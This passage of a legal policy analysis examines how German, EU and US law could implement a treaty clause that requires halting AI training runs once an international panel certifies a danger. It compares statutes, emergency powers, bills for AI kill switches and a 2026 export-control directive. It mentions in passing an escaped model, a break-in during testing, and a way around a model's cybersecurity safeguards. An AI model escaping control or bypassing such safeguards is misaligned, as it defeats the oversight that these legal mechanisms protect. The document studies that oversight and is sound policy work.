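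The statute must also be detailed. Under the doctrine of essential matters, parliament must settle questions essential to fundamental rights itself rather than leave them to the executive. The Court applied this doctrine to nuclear power in its 1978 decision on the Kalkar fast breeder reactor. The legislature had to decide whether to allow the technology at all, but it could then require precautions according to the state of science and technology without listing them. By analogy, a halt statute would have to name the dangers, the compute threshold, the authority in charge and the maximum length of a halt. The panel could then judge, by current scientific methods, whether a particular model presents one of those dangers. The statute approving the treaty might be enough if the treaty contained all this, but Clause A names no authority and sets no time limit.

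In November 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld pandemic restrictions that were triggered automatically. From April that year, a federal statute imposed night curfews and limits on private gatherings in any district where the weekly count of new infections exceeded 100 per 100,000 people for three days in a row. The Robert Koch Institute, a federal health agency, published the figures, and no authority had to decide whether the restrictions should apply. The court accepted that parliament may write a law that takes effect without a further decision, and it gave the legislature room for judgement because the science was still uncertain. But parliament had chosen the threshold, and the restrictions expired after about ten weeks.

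The judges were more critical of a law that required health workers to prove that they were vaccinated or had recovered from the disease. Two federal agencies published the criteria for this proof on their websites and could change them at any time. In February 2022 the Court expressed doubts about this arrangement, and a few weeks later parliament moved the criteria into the statute. The agencies could rewrite the rule itself, whereas the infection figures had only determined whether an existing rule applied. A panel that certifies a danger would also only determine whether a rule applies, as long as the statute defines the danger.

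Article 14 protects property. Under the Court's case law, an expropriation requires the state to acquire the property, so a halt would not be one if the company kept its chips and models. The state may still owe compensation. After the 2011 reactor accident at Fukushima, the Bundestag brought forward the end of nuclear power in Germany. The Court largely upheld the law in 2016 but required compensation for some of the operators' losses, including investments they had made in the months between the Bundestag's extension of the reactors' lifetimes and its reversal. If a halt became permanent, a developer could make a similar claim for computing power it had bought because of government encouragement.

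Germany's first response to Fukushima shows the risk of improvising an emergency shutdown. In March 2011 German authorities told operators to shut the oldest reactors for three months, relying on an existing clause of the Atomic Energy Act. In 2013 an administrative court in Hesse declared the order for RWE's Biblis plant unlawful because the authority had not given the company a hearing or shown that the clause's conditions were met.

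An authority that tried to halt AI training today would be in a weaker position, because AI law has no equivalent of that clause. General police law allows action against a concrete danger, but normally only against whoever causes it. The police can act against uninvolved people when nothing else would work, usually with compensation. These powers might support an order to stop the one training run that produced an escaped model, but would hardly support a nationwide halt.

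### Giving the panel its own authority

Article 24(1) of the Basic Law lets Germany transfer sovereign powers to an international organisation by statute, and the organisation's decisions can then bind people in Germany directly. In 1981 the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, could charge airlines for flying through German airspace, and that the airlines had to contest the charges in Belgian courts. The European Patent Office similarly grants patents that take effect in Germany.

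The Bundestag could try to give an AI project the power to stop training in the same way. It would have to define that power precisely, and the Court would require adequate protection of fundamental rights, including access to an independent tribunal. A technical panel that meets in private and hears no appeals would not qualify. The project would need something like a small court that could hear a developer within days. The older cases may not extend this far, because an air traffic charge is a much lighter burden than closing a business. If a company refused to comply, German police would still have to enter the data centre.

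### What the European Commission can already do

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. The strictest rules cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 FLOP. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about such a risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce it. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

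These powers mainly concern the market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market, so the Commission probably could not order a company to stop training an unreleased model. The Commission could threaten to keep the finished model out of Europe, but that would not stop a training run within 24 hours. For a model already on sale, it could perhaps demand a pause in further training to reduce the risk.

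The AI Act already lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the Commission a "qualified alert" when the panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission can then use its powers to investigate, but it does not have to.

The Act may also limit what Germany can do alone. It is meant to provide one set of rules for the EU market, and its preamble rules out national restrictions on developing AI systems unless the Act authorises them. A German halt statute would probably have to rely on the member states' responsibility for national security. The EU also has the exclusive right to conclude treaties that could affect its common rules, so Germany might need the EU to join the AI treaty or permit Germany to sign it. If the EU joined, it could adopt a regulation letting the Commission order halts in all 27 member states.

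### What an American developer could claim

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. A halt order would let a company keep its chips, so courts would weigh the financial loss, the company's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. Older cases favour the government. In 1942 the War Production Board closed gold mines so that miners would move to mines producing metals needed for the war. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court denied the owners compensation because the government had not taken possession of the mines or used them. In 2002 the Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A halt of a few weeks would therefore probably require no compensation.

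The same amendment guarantees due process, which normally means notice and a hearing before the government stops someone's business. In an emergency, the hearing can come afterwards. The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 requires an immediate stop to mining that creates an imminent danger to the public. The Supreme Court upheld this requirement in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), partly because a mine operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. Under the Act, a stop order also expires after 30 days unless the government holds a hearing at or near the mine.

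A halt statute could copy these deadlines. But a mine inspector has seen the mine, whereas the panel may have examined only another company's model. A developer would need a chance to show that the certified danger does not apply to its own run, and perhaps to see the evidence behind the certification, some of which might be secret.

A developer might also claim that training a model is a form of speech. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida was not prepared, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Even if training counted as speech, courts generally uphold limits that apply regardless of what is expressed, as a compute limit would, if they serve an important public interest and do not restrict much more speech than necessary. The developer's claim would be stronger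 against a halt that covered only models able to explain certain subjects.

### Could a president use existing laws?

Without a new statute, a president would have to fit a halt order into a law that Congress wrote for another purpose.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president give defence contracts priority and allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defence. He could claim to be allocating computing power away from training. But in the gold mine case the government wanted the workers for other mines, while a halt order would leave the chips idle. The Act also limits when he can use this power to control the general civilian market, and most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

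The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions and property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, but only to deal with a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. A dangerous training run in Texas does not obviously meet either condition, although the government might point to foreign shareholders or customers. The Act also exempts "informational materials", and judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban the Chinese-owned video app TikTok in 2020.

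Export controls have come closest to halting AI training. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to ensure it complied. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, but said it had received no detailed written support for this concern. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that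 the Commerce Department had sent an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a company needs an export licence.

The directive shows that the government can take a model out of use within hours. But it restricted access and did not forbid training. A similar order could hamper a training run if many of the engineers were foreign nationals, but a team of US citizens could lawfully continue. According to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026), the department had lifted the controls by 1 July without ever explaining them. If the department can lift an order without giving reasons, treaty partners could not count on it to last.

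A court might also apply the major questions doctrine to any of these laws, as it did to the tariffs. *Major Questions About International Agreements*, a law review article, argues against applying the doctrine to laws that carry out international agreements, because Congress cannot dictate terms that the president still has to negotiate.

### Bills that would create the power

Several bills would let a US official stop a dangerous system, but none had become law by late November, according to Tam's *United States*. The most relevant is the SAFE AI Act, which is still only a discussion draft. It would provide "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues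 write that the Secretary of Commerce would receive this authority almost at once, while most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems that an operator offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The bill therefore might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it, which began inside a test of an unreleased model. A trigger for halting training has to cover unreleased models, because those are the ones in training.

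The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes further. It would pause the development of systems above 10^25 operations until a new federal department had a review process, and would direct the government to seek international agreements, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*. Landes reported in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both versions are still in committee. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what form their AI legislation will take.

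California may act first. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to explore an AI "kill switch" (AFP, *California governor signs order to explore AI 'kill switch'*, 2026). According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the resulting state report proposes emergency orders that could stop training and would stay in force while a company appealed. The state would step in only if the company could not or would not contain a grave danger itself. Such orders could apply to many leading developers. But if California tied them to an international panel's findings, companies could argue that the state was conducting its own foreign policy, which the Constitution leaves to the federal government.

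### Three ways to write the statute

A legislature that wanted to give effect to Clause A could choose among at least three drafts. The views on legality in this table are inferences.

| Draft | Germany | United States | Delay after certification | Room for political refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The panel's finding binds developers directly | Possible, if the law defines the dangers and developers can reach a court quickly | Doubtful, and probably invalid if the panel also sets the rules | None | None in law, but the government may not enforce it |
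| A statute obliges a national agency to order the halt | Probably lawful | Probably lawful, if the agency can reject a defective certification | A few hours to a day | Small |
| The finding gives a national official 72 hours to order a halt, which lapses after 30 days unless the legislature extends it | Lawful, if the statute is precise | Lawful, and the safest of the three | Up to three days | Large |

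**Direct effect.** In Germany, the Bundestag could transfer power to the project under Article 24(1), or enact a ban that takes effect when the panel issues its certification. The pandemic ruling supports such a ban, although a German agency supplied the figures in that case. In the United States, developers would object that no American official had made the decision.

Even a finding with direct effect might not be enforced. Congress passed a law that banned TikTok from 19 January 2025 unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and repeated the instruction for months. A president who disagreed with the panel could do the same with an automatic halt.

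**A duty on an agency.** Here the panel certifies the danger, and an agency such as the Commerce Department or Germany's Federal Network Agency must order developers to stop. The agency could check only whether the certification was genuine and within the panel's powers. It would need to keep a current list of large data centres and their operators, because it could not compile one in a day.

Lawsuits could defeat the deadline. In Germany a company's objection normally suspends an official order until the authorities or courts have dealt with it. The statute would have to rule out this suspension, though a judge could still restore it in urgent proceedings. In the United States filing a lawsuit does not suspend an order, but a federal judge can block one within hours. Since 2025 such a ruling has generally protected only the companies that sue. But if the largest developer won one, its competitors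 would have little reason to keep their own training paused.

A draft with a 72-hour window lets the official consider the evidence and decline to act. German law has used an international declaration in a similar way. From November 2020, the Bundestag itself could find an "epidemic situation of national importance", and one possible ground was that the World Health Organization had declared an emergency and the disease threatened to enter Germany. From 2021, the finding lapsed unless the Bundestag renewed it within three months. In the United States, the mining law's 30-day limit is a close parallel.

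Clause A would have to change, because it allows only 24 hours and an official who used the full 72 would put the country in breach. The statute should also bar a second order on the same facts, or the official could renew a halt every month without the legislature's approval. In the United States, extending the halt would take a new law, which the president could veto. In Germany, a Bundestag resolution might be enough if the statute provided for it.

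The treaty would need a matching limit, as with any sunset date. If each certification also lapsed after 30 days, the panel would have to show that the danger persisted before it could ask for another halt.
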